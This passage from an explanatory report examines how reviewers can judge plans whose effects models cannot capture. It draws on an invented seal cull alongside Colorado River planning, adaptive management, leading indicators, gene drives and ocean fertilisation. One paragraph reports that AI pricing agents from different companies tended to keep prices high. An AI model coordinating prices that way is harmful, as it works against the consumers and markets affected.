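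The International Whaling Commission pioneered this approach. Butterworth writes that it then spread slowly but steadily, and cites a 2006 list of 17 resources. The body that coordinates fisheries advice in the north-east Atlantic did about 30 such evaluations between 2013 and 2018.

Results from the sea are harder to interpret than results from a simulation. Punt and colleagues include a case study of the bowhead whales off Alaska and north-eastern Russia, which Indigenous communities hunt in small numbers. The population has grown for decades, but it was growing before the Commission adopted a tested rule for the hunt, so the growth is weak evidence for the rule. The Commission also has a tested rule for commercial whaling, but has never used it to set a catch because the ban that began in the 1980s is still in place.

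The other case study is the northern Pacific sardine. American managers closed the main sardine fishery in 2015, after the estimated stock fell below the level at which the harvest rule ends directed fishing. The rule stopped the fishing as intended, but the stock had already shrunk substantially. Sardine numbers also rise and fall widely without any fishing, so it's hard to say how much better or worse another rule would have done.

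### The Colorado River in 23,508 futures

The Colorado River is a larger test of robust decision making, and enough time has passed to compare the analysis with events. The river supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell and, further downstream, Lake Mead. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates their dams, has followed a set of rules adopted in 2007. According to Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025), planners based those rules on the historical record of the river's flow, so the rules mainly covered droughts like those the river had already had.

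The Bureau first used the newer methods in a study it completed with the seven states in 2012, as *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) recounts. The analysts took many possible sequences of river flow, some from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models. They combined these with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. They then simulated the river month by month to 2060 in each of the 23,508 resulting futures.

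One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead above an elevation of 1,000 feet. The search for failure conditions found that existing management was likely to miss this aim when two things happened together:

- the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers roughly a football field to a depth of one foot)
- there was an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million acre-feet a year

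The study noted that the river had met both conditions before. The analysts reduced thousands of futures to two numbers that anyone could compare with the flow records.

They also tested four packages of measures, such as saving water on farms, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. In each package, the simulated managers added measures as the reservoirs and the river fell. The packages helped, but in many plausible futures none was enough. In futures with a declining river, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year.

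| | Condition in the 2012 study | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow, in million acre-feet a year | Below 15 | 14.6 from 1906 to 2024, and 12.4 from 2000 to 2024 |
| Driest eight years | Average below 13 | Met, since a 25-year average of 12.4 is impossible without such a period |
| Level of Lake Mead | Failure at 1,000 feet | 1,038 feet at the end of September 2026 |

The flow figures come from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), and the lake level comes from Trapnell's *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (2026). Lake Mead fell below its previous record low on 14 August 2026, and Lake Powell fell below its own the next day (Post Independent, *The Colorado River's largest reservoirs plummet to all-time lows*, 2026). The river's natural flow into Lake Powell that spring and early summer had been only 18% of average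 (Discover Magazine, *Lake Powell Rose More Than 20 Feet After Fall Storms*, 2026). Heavy autumn rain later raised Lake Powell from about 23% to 26% full (KSUT, *Recent rains were 'a drop in the bucket' for Colorado River reservoir water*, 2026).

The study had therefore identified conditions that mattered. This is weaker evidence that its method does better than a simpler one. The drought began in 2000, so the analysts had already seen more than ten years of it, and someone who extended the flows from those years into the future would have worried about Lake Mead too. The lake has also stayed above 1,000 feet so far, although managers have taken emergency measures almost continuously in recent years.

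The states knew the failure conditions but had still not agreed on long-term rules when the Bureau of Reclamation published *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) in July. The document concludes that the 2007 rules were not robust enough and warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs. In August the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework under which it expects to set new operating rules about every two years. Reviewers can use robust decision making to find out when a plan fails, but somebody still needs the authority to share out the losses. The invented fishery would have the same problem with the northern port.

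### What all the models leave out

The three fishery models in the invented example disagree about what seals eat, but they all assume that seals stay where they are. Suppose this is wrong. When hunters start shooting in one bay, the seals move to sheltered water nearby, where young hake gather. A small cull scatters many seals and kills few. A full cull scatters them too, but leaves too few to do as much damage. A fourth model that includes this movement might give these scores:

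| Plan | Score when seals move away from hunters | Largest regret under all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Full cull | 60 | 45 |
| Quota cut only | 60 | 30 |
| Small cull with quota cut | 10 | 50 |

The plan that was previously best by minimax regret is now the worst of the three. Running the first three models a million more times would not have revealed this, because seals don't move under any combination of their assumptions. The extra runs might even have made the reviewers more confident.

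The Bureau of Reclamation found an omission like this in its own work. *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (Callihan, 2026) describes how the Bureau ran each alternative for its 2026 decision through 400 simulated sequences of river flow. The Bureau calls the river's future deeply uncertain because scientists don't agree on how likely each possibility is, so it wanted the sequences to cover as many kinds of future as possible. But researchers at Utah State University found that none of its existing collections of sequences combined a long-term drying trend with swings between wet and dry years at least as large as today's. That combination would be a severe test, because the river would keep losing water and still have extreme years.

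The researchers built 100 new flow sequences to fill the gap. They drew on flows observed since 1931, arranged wet and dry years in patterns reconstructed from before modern records, and added a downward trend based on rising temperatures. They then increased the variation in flow, because climate models indicate that rain and snow could become more variable. The Bureau of Reclamation now uses these sequences as the reference case when it looks for the conditions in which an alternative fails.

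An algorithm completed the 400 by picking, from two further collections, the sequences most different from those already chosen. It measured difference with 13 statistics, such as the flow in the driest ten years, all taken at one point on the river. This is a sensible way to avoid testing the same drought repeatedly. But these statistics can't distinguish two futures with the same flows and different water laws, so a broad set of futures can still be narrow in some way that nobody measured.

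Having independent teams build the models is a partial remedy. If each of three teams has a 30% chance of overlooking the seals' movement, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three overlook it is 2.7%. If they all learned from the same textbook and use the same surveys, that chance could be close to 30%. Differences in the teams' training and data therefore matter more than the number of teams. The Colorado case supports having outsiders examine the models, though the university was working with the Bureau rather than as its rival. On Macquarie Island, a second team of ecologists pointed out the failing virus supply, but only after the damage had occurred.

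An AI could also write rival models. Algorithms have already helped to search for counterexamples within a single model. In an early RAND study of climate policy, analysts compared a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with technology subsidies, across 1,611 futures. The combination did better unless both the damage from climate change and the obstacles to new technology were small. The analysts had examined only six of the model's 30 uncertain inputs, so they used an algorithm to search the others for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none. But the algorithm could only change numbers within that model, so this kind of search could not find a missing link such as the seal movement.

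Reviewers could ask a language model to propose new links, such as ten different ways the small cull might reduce the hake stock, with an observation that would test each one. The evidence that this would catch shared omissions is only indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Critics of simulated societies have warned that language models tend towards the most probable answer, and pricing agents built on different companies' models shared a tendency to keep prices high. Ten AI-written models may therefore leave out the same thing. Reviewers would be safer treating each one as a suggestion to investigate than giving it a weight in an average, since an AI can write fifty versions of one view as easily as two.

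James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. The method starts from the written plan instead of the models. Planners look for load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and ask which of these could stop being true during the plan's lifetime. For each one that could, they consider how to make it less likely to fail, what to do if it starts to fail, and which signs would warn them.

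In the invented fishery, the small cull depends on seals staying where they are, and the hunting itself could drive them elsewhere. The authority could have hunters approach from the side nearest the young hake, so that fleeing seals head away from the fish. It could also prepare to move the hunt to another bay, and tag some seals before the first season so that it would notice if they moved.

The main argument for this method is that it doesn't depend on what the modellers included. There is little evidence that it works, though. Military planners have used it, and robust decision making includes ideas from it, but neither shows that it finds more omissions than a careful reading of the plan would. The method also relies on somebody noticing an assumption that the plan never mentions. A panel of economists and fish biologists might not think of the seals' movements, so the reviewers should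 ask hunters and skippers to go through the plan as well.

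## Can a plan be carried out in stages and stopped in time?

All three models of the invented fishery left out the fact that seals flee from hunters, but anyone on a hunting boat would see it happen. Reviewers who don't trust their models can approve a small first stage of the plan, measure what happens, and then decide about the rest.

Ecologists call this adaptive management. C.S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it in the mid-1970s. According to Rist and colleagues' *Adaptive management*, they were responding to how much was uncertain in managing natural resources, and to frustration with attempts to predict by modelling. *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* sets out the usual cycle. Managers agree on objectives with the people affected, choose actions they can compare, carry them out and monitor the response. They then change what they do, write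 down what they learned and start again.

The founders of adaptive management wanted managers to run real experiments. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive management of renewable resources*, argued that "deliberately experimental policies" should be a basic part of the work. If hunters cull seals in every bay and the hake then decline, nobody can tell whether the cull or a warm winter caused it. If they cull in three bays and leave three similar bays alone, the warm winter affects all six, so a difference between the two groups is evidence of the cull's effect. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, compares the method with laboratory experiments and with trial and error. He warns that what managers learn may not let them predict or control the system in time.

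Carrying out a plan in stages protects people only if its effects appear early, appear at a small scale, and can be undone. The parts of the invented plan differ on all three conditions.

| Part of the plan | Do effects show early? | Do they show at a small scale? | Can people undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal cull | No, because young hake need years to reach a catchable size | Only if seals and hake stay in the bay | Seals may return, but a collapsed hake stock may not |
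| Quota cut | Incomes fall at once, but the stock responds over years | No, because all the ports fish the same stock | The authority can raise the quota, but owners may already have scrapped boats |
| Quota leasing | Prices appear within weeks, and crews lose work within a season or two | Partly, because a few leases hardly move the price | Leases end with the season, but a closed ice plant may stay closed |

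Some actions have no small version at all, such as releasing a gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population).

### How much happens before a halt

The number of seals that hunters kill before a halt is at most the monthly rate multiplied by the number of months from when the damage becomes detectable to when the hunting stops.

Suppose hunters in the invented fishery kill 200 seals a month, the authority surveys the hake once a year, and the minister needs two months to decide. If the damage becomes detectable just after a survey, nobody sees it for 12 months. The minister then takes two more months, so hunters kill up to 14 × 200 = 2,800 more seals before the halt.

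If the reviewers want that number to be no more than 1,000, they have two options:

- Keep the rate at 200 and cut the delay to five months, which means a survey every three months.
- Keep the yearly survey and cut the rate to 71 seals a month.

A faster decision helps much less. Even if software read the survey and stopped the hunt the same day, hunters could still have killed 2,400 seals. Automation can also make the problem worse by raising the rate of action. A program that approves 20 leases an hour, day and night, would approve 3,360 between weekly inspections. A weekly cap on the executor's actions limits this without more frequent inspections.

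The calculation covers only the seals killed, but the ecosystem keeps changing after the last hunt. In the invented three-species food web, suppose seals eat a lot of the other fish (q = 0.8, with s = 0.3 and p = 0.5), one unit of time is two years, and the cull holds seals one unit below their usual number for the planned three years. When the cull ends, hake are about 0.06 above their starting number, so it looks like a success. But hake drop below their starting number about a year later and reach their lowest point, about 0.10 below it, a little over four years after the cull ends.

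This happens because the other fish multiplies during the cull, and the returning seals start eating hake again before they have reduced the other fish's numbers. By the time a survey finds the decline, the cull has already ended, so it can't be stopped in response.

The reviewers could require a waiting period between stages that is longer than the slowest effect they know about, which in this example would be more than four years. But a stock that has been shrinking for twenty years may not last that long.

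### Telling a decline from a bad survey

The figure of 2,800 depends on the assumption that the first survey after the damage detects it. Real survey results vary from year to year even when the stock doesn't, because boats may trawl through a dense shoal or miss one.

A standard formula gives the number of surveys needed before the cull, and the same number again after it:

surveys on each side = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (random error ÷ decline)²

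The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the surveys an 80% chance of detecting a decline of the stated size. If each survey has a random error of 30% and the reviewers want to detect a 20% decline, the formula gives 35.3, so they need 36 surveys before the cull and 36 after, which takes 72 years at one survey a year. Detecting a 40% decline would take nine surveys on each side, and detecting a 10% decline would take 142.

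The authority can cut this time to about four years on each side by surveying ten separate sites each year, but only if the errors at the ten sites are independent. If a warm year drives hake into deeper water everywhere, all ten surveys will be too low. If such shared conditions cause half of the variance (the square of the random error), the authority needs about 20 years on each side.

Surveying ten more sites where nobody hunts would bring this back to about four years, which is the practical reason for leaving some bays alone. This holds only if the warm year affects hunted and unhunted sites equally, so that it drops out of the comparison.

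Even with good sites, four years of surveys and a two-month decision would take 50 months. The planned three-year cull would be over by then, and hunters would have killed 7,200 seals at 200 a month.

The reviewers could act on weaker evidence. For example, the officer could halt the cull whenever a single survey is at least 20% below the survey taken before the cull. With a 30% error in each survey, this rule would catch a true 20% decline only half the time, and it would stop the cull needlessly in about a third of cases where nothing had changed. That may still be acceptable if a needless halt means losing one season's hunting and a missed decline means losing the hake stock. The 5% level is a convention meant to limit claims of effects that don't exist, and reviewers who fear an irreversible loss have reason to accept more false alarms.

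### Why a pilot can mislead about the full plan

The effects measured in a pilot can be accurate and still be a poor guide to what a larger programme would do. Suppose a town has 100 people looking for work and only 40 jobs. An agency coaches half of them, who then get 25 of the jobs, while the other half get 15. Half of the coached group find work, compared with 30% of the rest, so coaching seems to raise the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points. But the coaching created no jobs, so if the agency coached all 100 people, 40 would still find work.

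Economists call this displacement. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues designed an experiment in France to detect it (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2012). The French labour ministry was paying private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been out of steady work for at least six months. The economists sorted 235 areas, each served by one public employment office, into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to offer the help to none of its eligible job seekers, one to a quarter, one to half, one to three quarters and one to all. They then chose the individuals at random.

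An ordinary trial only compares people with and without the offer in the same area. Because some areas had no programme, the economists could also compare people without the offer in areas with and without the programme. If the programme took jobs from these people, they should do worse in the areas where others were getting help.

| Comparison after eight months, among people without a job at the start | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
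|---|---|
| People with an offer and people without one, in the same areas | +2.5 percentage points |
| People without an offer in areas with the programme, and people in areas without it | −2.1 percentage points |
| People with an offer, and people in areas without the programme | About +0.4 percentage points |

Only about a third of those offered a place enrolled, so the effect on people who took part was larger than the effect on everyone with an offer. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 had a long-term job within eight months because of the programme. But for every 1,000 participants there were also about 2,300 other eligible job seekers in the same areas, and 48 of them missed out on a job because of it. An ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 57 jobs and not measured the losses. After 12 months, even the participants' advantage had gone.

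The evidence for displacement is weaker than these figures suggest. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the range of plausible net effects on jobs includes zero. Displacement appeared clearly among men but not among women, which the economists had not expected and couldn't fully explain. They also cite a British study of a similar programme that found no significant effect on untreated young people. In theory, nobody has to lose if employers create more jobs when people search better. The French losses were largest where jobs were scarcest. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts them at 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets.

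The experiment couldn't establish that the losses grew as the programme expanded, although varying the share of people with an offer should have shown this. Eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them with an offer from a quarter to three quarters raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by less than ten percentage points. Comparison with areas that had no programme revealed the displacement, so if reviewers can test only two intensities, one should probably be zero.

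A pilot of quota leasing in the invented fishery could mislead in the same way. Five boats allowed to lease in quota would find plenty of willing owners and pay little. Once every boat could do so, they would bid against one another until the lease price took most of the gain. The pilot's skippers would accurately report higher profits, which would lead the reviewers to expect too much from the full scheme.

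The authority could copy the French design by setting different leasing limits in different ports, including none in some. But the French experiment worked because each area was nearly a separate job market. Only 17% of eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had to move for it. Boats from every port fish the same hake and could lease from one another. The authority could forbid leases between ports during the pilot, but the pilot would then exclude what people in the northern port fear most, the movement of quota from north to south.

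People also behave differently when they know a trial is temporary. No owner would scrap a boat because of a one-season pilot, but several might if leasing became permanent.

Early results can also mislead. In another randomised pilot of job-search help, Cottier, Flueckiger and colleagues found that employment rose in the first year, but the gain vanished in the second and became a loss in the third (*Does Job Search Assistance Really Raise Employment?*). People who received help found jobs faster but also lost them faster. A ministry that decided after 12 months would have expanded a programme that later reduced employment.

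### What happened when managers tried

Adaptive management has a long record, most of it disappointing. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters looked back on more than 100 attempts, from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. He counted most as failures because nobody ever carried out the planned experiment. That differs from an experiment that ran and gave no answer. He traced most of the failures to three causes:

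- Managers lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments need.
- Decision makers were unwilling to admit that they were uncertain.
- Nobody was willing to do all the hard work of planning and running a complicated new programme.

The fishery illustrates the second cause. A minister who has told the northern port that the cull will bring back the hake can't comfortably announce that it will skip three bays because nobody knows whether it works. *Adaptive Management: From More Talk to Real Action* adds that many managers regard admitting uncertainty as admitting incompetence, and that others believe they are already managing adaptively because they do some monitoring.

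A later review, *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), found 1,336 articles on the subject. Only 61 explicitly claimed to apply the method, and these described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* cites this review for the claim that fewer than 1% of adaptive management studies included monitoring data. That figure understates how often projects monitored their results, because many of the articles describe no project that could have produced data. About a quarter of the 54 projects had published monitoring data, and some of the others may have monitored without publishing. The reviewers also found a small but growing number of projects that had applied the method effectively to complex problems.

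A legal duty to manage adaptively doesn't guarantee the monitoring that adaptive management depends on. California's Marine Life Protection Act required an adaptive approach to evaluating protected areas, and many interested groups helped choose the sites. But Walters, in a comment on *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, says there was little commitment to the monitoring needed to find out which areas were doing any good.

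Monitoring also has little value if no decision depends on it. *Biodiversity Monitoring in Impact Assessment Follow-up* examined reports that three consultancies had prepared for a large mine in the Brazilian Amazon. Some of the reports described the fieldwork too vaguely to compare results over the years. The reports mainly served to satisfy the monitoring requirement, and they gave the mine's managers no guidance on what to improve.

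Managers can also claim success without defining it. *Integrated Ecosystem Assessments* cites a review of projects to restore salmon habitat. More than two thirds reported success, but fewer than half had clear criteria for it, so at least one in six reported success without them. More than a third of the projects had too little monitoring to tell whether the restoration had worked.

#### Checking old predictions

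Regulators in many countries require developers to predict a project's environmental impact before building it, and researchers can later compare the predictions with what happened. These comparisons give reviewers some idea of how much to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to approve a project. Such checks are rare. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, refers to only a handful of studies.

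*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) tested the predictions that were specific enough to check with numbers. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. Accuracy here means how close the predicted amounts came to the measured ones, not the share of predictions that came true. It averaged 53% where the impact was as predicted or milder, but only 33% where the impact was worse than predicted, which is where a regulator most needs an accurate forecast.

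*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a British study, reports better results. It used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check 488 of the predictions and judged 383 of those, or about 79%, accurate or nearly accurate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Buckley's result, because the auditors sorted predictions into categories while Buckley measured the size of the errors. A prediction such as "traffic will increase slightly" can be judged accurate, but it gives no number from which to calculate an error.

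The auditors could confirm only 44% of all 865 British predictions as accurate or nearly so, because so many could not be checked. An audit that starts from the predictions also can't count effects that nobody predicted. Even if all of the Macquarie Island cat plan's predictions about cats had been correct, an audit of them would have missed the end of the virus supply.

For the fishery, the reviewers can at least insist that the planner make predictions that could later be proved wrong. An example is "the survey average at the ten hunted sites will be at least 10% above that at the unhunted sites by year five", whereas "hake will benefit" is too vague to test.

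### Monitoring the assumptions behind the approval

Hake numbers respond slowly and surveys are noisy, so the officer needs warning signs that change sooner. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) proposes deriving them from the assumptions people relied on when they judged a system safe. Leveson takes the idea partly from RAND's assumption-based planning. She defines a leading indicator as a sign that one of these assumptions has failed or become dangerously weak, so someone must act to prevent an accident.

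Collecting more data is not enough. Leveson notes that NASA's space shuttle programme was gathering 600 measurements a month just before it lost the shuttle *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the loss. In 1984, a gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had listed most of the practices that led to it, but the company never made sure that anyone corrected them. When the plant switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, someone also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the early warning.

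Leveson therefore wants every indicator to come with the assumption it tests, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if the assumption has failed. People should settle the response in advance, because bad news is easier to explain away when they still have to decide what to do about it. She suggests giving the job to an independent organisation if project managers are under pressure to carry on.

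Applied to the invented fishery, with invented thresholds, this might give:

| Assumption | Check | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals in the bay eat mainly hake | An ecologist examines the stomachs of culled seals every month | The other fish makes up more than half of the contents | The officer suspends the cull until ecologists have redone the food-web analysis |
| The survey can detect a serious decline | The officer counts the sites surveyed each year | Fewer than nine of the ten | The officer issues no cull permits for the next season |
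| Northern crews keep their work | The port's harbourmaster reports days at sea each month | 20% below the same month in the previous year, two months running | The authority stops new leases out of the port |
| The minister can decide within two months | The officer records the days from survey to decision | More than 60 | The cull stops until the minister decides |

The stomachs could show within a month or two what the hake survey might take years to show, and the hunters already have the carcasses. The last row is there because the stopping-delay calculation would be wrong if the minister took six months. Leveson gives a similar example from NASA, where rising approval times would be a sign that engineers might soon start working around the approvals. Under the second row, the cull stops if the money for monitoring runs out, which is one of the three causes of failure that Walters found.

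People can also act to keep an assumption true or prepare for its failure, as assumption-based planning recommends, so not every assumption needs constant watching. Before the cull begins, the authority could pay for ten years of surveys. It could also keep back some of the quota for northern crews in case leasing leaves the port short of quota. Leveson adds signposts, which are foreseeable changes, such as a new fish-processing plant in the south, that should trigger a fresh look at the plan.

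Like RAND's planners, Leveson includes any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. This suits a fishery where nobody has a basis for estimating the probabilities, but it can produce a long list. When she and others applied an early version of her method to NASA's safety organisation, they found 250 risks. Most didn't need continual checking, because people could prevent or prepare for them in advance.

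The evidence that such programmes prevent accidents is thin. Leveson documented assumptions for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but she calls that experience anecdotal and "clearly not scientific proof". Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a drinking-water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the operators. Management and staff considered 14 important enough to adopt. So people who run a plant can learn from the exercise, but nobody has yet shown that the new signs appear before accidents and not at other times.

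An indicator can also test only an assumption that somebody has written down. When an accident happens without warning, Leveson recommends that the organisation find out why no indicator predicted it, add the missing one, and look for others left out for the same reason. A water plant's operators can usually learn this way from a minor incident, but in the fishery the first clear sign of a missing assumption might be a hake stock too small to recover.

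## When should a plan be refused because its effects cannot be modelled?

Models, limits and stages can all fail for the same plan. Regulators have already had to decide on such plans, including proposals to release gene drives and to fertilise the ocean. Both resemble the invented seal cull, because they would change one part of an ecosystem to get a benefit from another.

### Gene drives

A gene drive copies itself, so when one parent carries a single copy, nearly all the offspring inherit it, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. Researchers hope to use drives against mosquitoes that spread malaria and mice that have invaded islands.

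In the simplest case, the spread is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of gene copies in the population that contain the drive, and suppose that an animal with one copy passes it to 95% of its offspring. If animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

q + 0.9 × q × (1 − q)

The gene drive starts at one copy in a thousand and reaches 45% after ten generations and 97% after thirteen. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about one in a thousand.

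The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommends testing drives in phases, adapted from World Health Organization guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes:

- Phase 0: plan the research and set thresholds for success.
- Phase 1: test the organisms in the laboratory.
- Phase 2: test them in the field where they can't easily spread, such as in large outdoor cages or on an island.
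- Phase 3: release them into the open environment in stages.
- Phase 4: keep monitoring after the release.

Under one hypothetical set of thresholds, the gene drive must reduce the target population by more than 60% within a year, with less than 1% interbreeding with other species in the area over ten generations. Researchers can return to an earlier phase if the results do not meet these thresholds.

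But releasing a gene drive may defeat the purpose of testing in stages. Researchers can limit a trial of modified insects that carry no drive by choosing how many to release and for how long. A drive is likely to persist in nature, so the first open release, or an escape during phase 2, could become the full release. One proposed remedy is to release a second drive that reverses the first. As of 2016, researchers had demonstrated reversal only in the laboratory, and the second drive would leave some of the gene-editing machinery in the animals. Because drives spread fast, monitoring also has to start before the release.

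The National Academies concluded that a few successful laboratory studies could not justify releasing gene drive modified organisms, and called for more research in the laboratory and the field. Their press release, *Gene drive modified organisms are not ready to be released into environment* (2016), noted that nobody had yet done an ecological risk assessment for such an organism.

Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London, began in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. According to Target Malaria (2025), the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release in July 2025, as did an ethics committee and the communities at the field sites. The team made one small release on 11 August. A week later the authorities told it to suspend all work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project.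 The same ministry supervised the biosafety agency that had issued one of the permits.

Semafor reported that the Burkina Faso government's statement did not make clear why it had ended the malaria project. According to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025), the ministry had sealed the mosquito facilities and would have the remaining samples destroyed. In a press release published by the African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), opponents alleged that the project had obtained consent through intimidation and false promises. This allegation conflicts with Target Malaria's account.

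The halt shows that permits and the agreement of nearby villages may not secure lasting consent from a national government. It is not evidence that the mosquitoes were dangerous, since no reasons were given. The government could also still stop this project effectively because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive, which would keep spreading the modification through the wild population even after the laboratory closed.

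### Ocean fertilisation

Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or another nutrient to the sea so that plankton multiply and take up carbon dioxide. Some of the carbon then sinks with them. It could also cause harmful algal blooms, deplete oxygen in deep water, and reduce plankton elsewhere by using up other nutrients. In 2008 the members of two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, decided to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research.

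*Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010), published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, sets out how to judge such research. Scientists must explain why no other method could answer their question. They must also commit to publishing the results, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment.

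The proposal also needs an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the expected consequences. Monitoring tests this statement, and if it proves wrong, the experiment may have to stop. Because fertilised water drifts, assessors consider the whole region where effects might be detectable. They approve an experiment only for a defined region and period. The government should reject the proposal or ask for a revision if the risks or uncertainties are "unacceptably high", a threshold the framework does not quantify.

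IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8) on the Amendment to the London Protocol* (2013) would make the rules stricter. A government could not issue a permit if the proposal described the activity too poorly to assess. If there is too little information to determine the likely effects, the activity "shall not be considered further". The scientists would also need to have the money for monitoring and contingency plans before they begin.

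The amendment is not yet in force because two thirds of the Protocol's members must accept it first. There were 43 members at the time, according to MarineLink's *Marine Geo-engineering to be Regulated*, so 29 would have to accept. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists only nine acceptances as of 2025. The earlier resolutions apply in the meantime. In October 2026 the treaties' members adopted assessment frameworks for research into fertilisation and two other methods (PortNews, *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods*, 2026). They said more research was needed before anyone could consider going beyond the research stage.

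Read strictly, a rule against activities with unknown effects would also forbid the experiments that could reveal those effects. Keeping experiments small largely avoids this problem, because assessors then need to predict only the experiment's own effects. They may accept a plankton bloom that lasts a few days even if nobody can predict the result of fertilising an entire ocean. But a small trial of a gene drive that might escape would not be as safe.

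### What these reviewers look for

Reviewers in the two fields consider much the same things, and the invented cull raises them too.

| Question | Gene drive | Ocean fertilisation | Invented seal cull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the harm? | In 2016, only in laboratory tests | A single bloom may pass in days, but repeated ones may have lasting effects | The seals may recover, but the hake may not |
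| Can effects spread beyond the site? | Yes, by design, and perhaps into related species | Yes, because the water moves | Yes, because seals and hake move |
| Would anyone detect harm in time? | Only if monitoring starts before the release | Only with measurements from before the experiment and from untreated sites | Perhaps from the seals' diet, but probably not from the hake survey |
| Whose consent do reviewers seek? | Local communities and regulators | All countries with jurisdiction or interests in the affected region | The ports, people who value seals, and the neighbouring state |
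| Who has to make the case? | The developers, before each phase | The scientists who propose the experiment | Nobody has decided |

The fertilisation rules say that governments should seek consent from affected countries, which stops short of giving each of them a veto.

The last row matters most when nobody can model the effects. If the evidence can't show whether a plan is safe or dangerous, whoever has the burden of proof loses. On the same evidence, reviewers will refuse the cull if the planner has to prove it safe and approve it if objectors have to prove it dangerous.

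### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, and his colleagues have argued that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an action that might cause ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. Small chances of ruin add up. Suppose a government approves ten plans a year, each with an independent 1% chance of causing ruin. It has about a 90% chance of avoiding ruin in the first year, but only about a 50% chance of avoiding it for seven years.

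Ordinary losses add up over many plans, but gains from successful plans can offset them, whereas no later gain can make up for ruin. A government that weighs each plan separately could judge all 70 plans worth the risk and still face an even chance of ruin overall.

This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same from one plan to the next. If reviewers allowed a 1% chance for the first plan and halved the limit with each new plan, the total chance would never exceed 2%. Taleb and his colleagues reserve the strict version of their argument for harm that could spread through a whole system, and leave local harm to ordinary risk management. A gene drive might meet that description. The collapse of one hake stock would be a disaster for one coast, so the argument supports caution by the fishery's reviewers but not an automatic ban.

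The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that refusal also carries risks, so a principle that forbids every risky option would forbid every option, including refusal. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer largely through trial and error, and that if they ban every trial that could go wrong, they lose the discoveries that would have protected them.

How much harm refusal does depends on the alternatives. Governments that refuse to fertilise the ocean can still cut emissions, and the treaties' members stress that fertilisation is no substitute for doing so. If modified mosquitoes would have reduced malaria, people die because their release was delayed.

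In the invented fishery, doing nothing could itself lead to an unrecoverable loss. Suppose the reviewers have these estimates:

| Option | Chance of collapse each year | Chance that the hake stock lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4% | 66% |
| Quota cut alone | 2% | 82% |
| Quota cut and seal cull, if nobody has missed anything | 1% | 90% |

If u is the chance that the cull destroys the stock through an unmodelled effect, the stock lasts ten years with a probability of (1 − u) × 90%. The cull is then better than doing nothing if u is below about 26%. A rule against any plan with unmodelled effects could therefore leave the hake in more danger, as Sunstein's objection implies.

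But the reviewers also have to compare the cull with the quota cut alone, and the cull is better only if u is below about 10%. They can't calculate u, but they know that three models missed the possibility that hunting might drive seals towards young hake, so they have little reason to be confident that u is that low. Sunstein's objection gives them a good reason to do something about the hake, but not to choose the cull.

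These estimates come partly from models that the reviewers have reason to doubt, and the comparison could change if the models are wrong. The reviewers should therefore ask for evidence about every option, including continuing to fish at the present rate. If skippers had to show that this rate was safe, twenty years of decline would count heavily against them.

### When the planner knows far more than the reviewers

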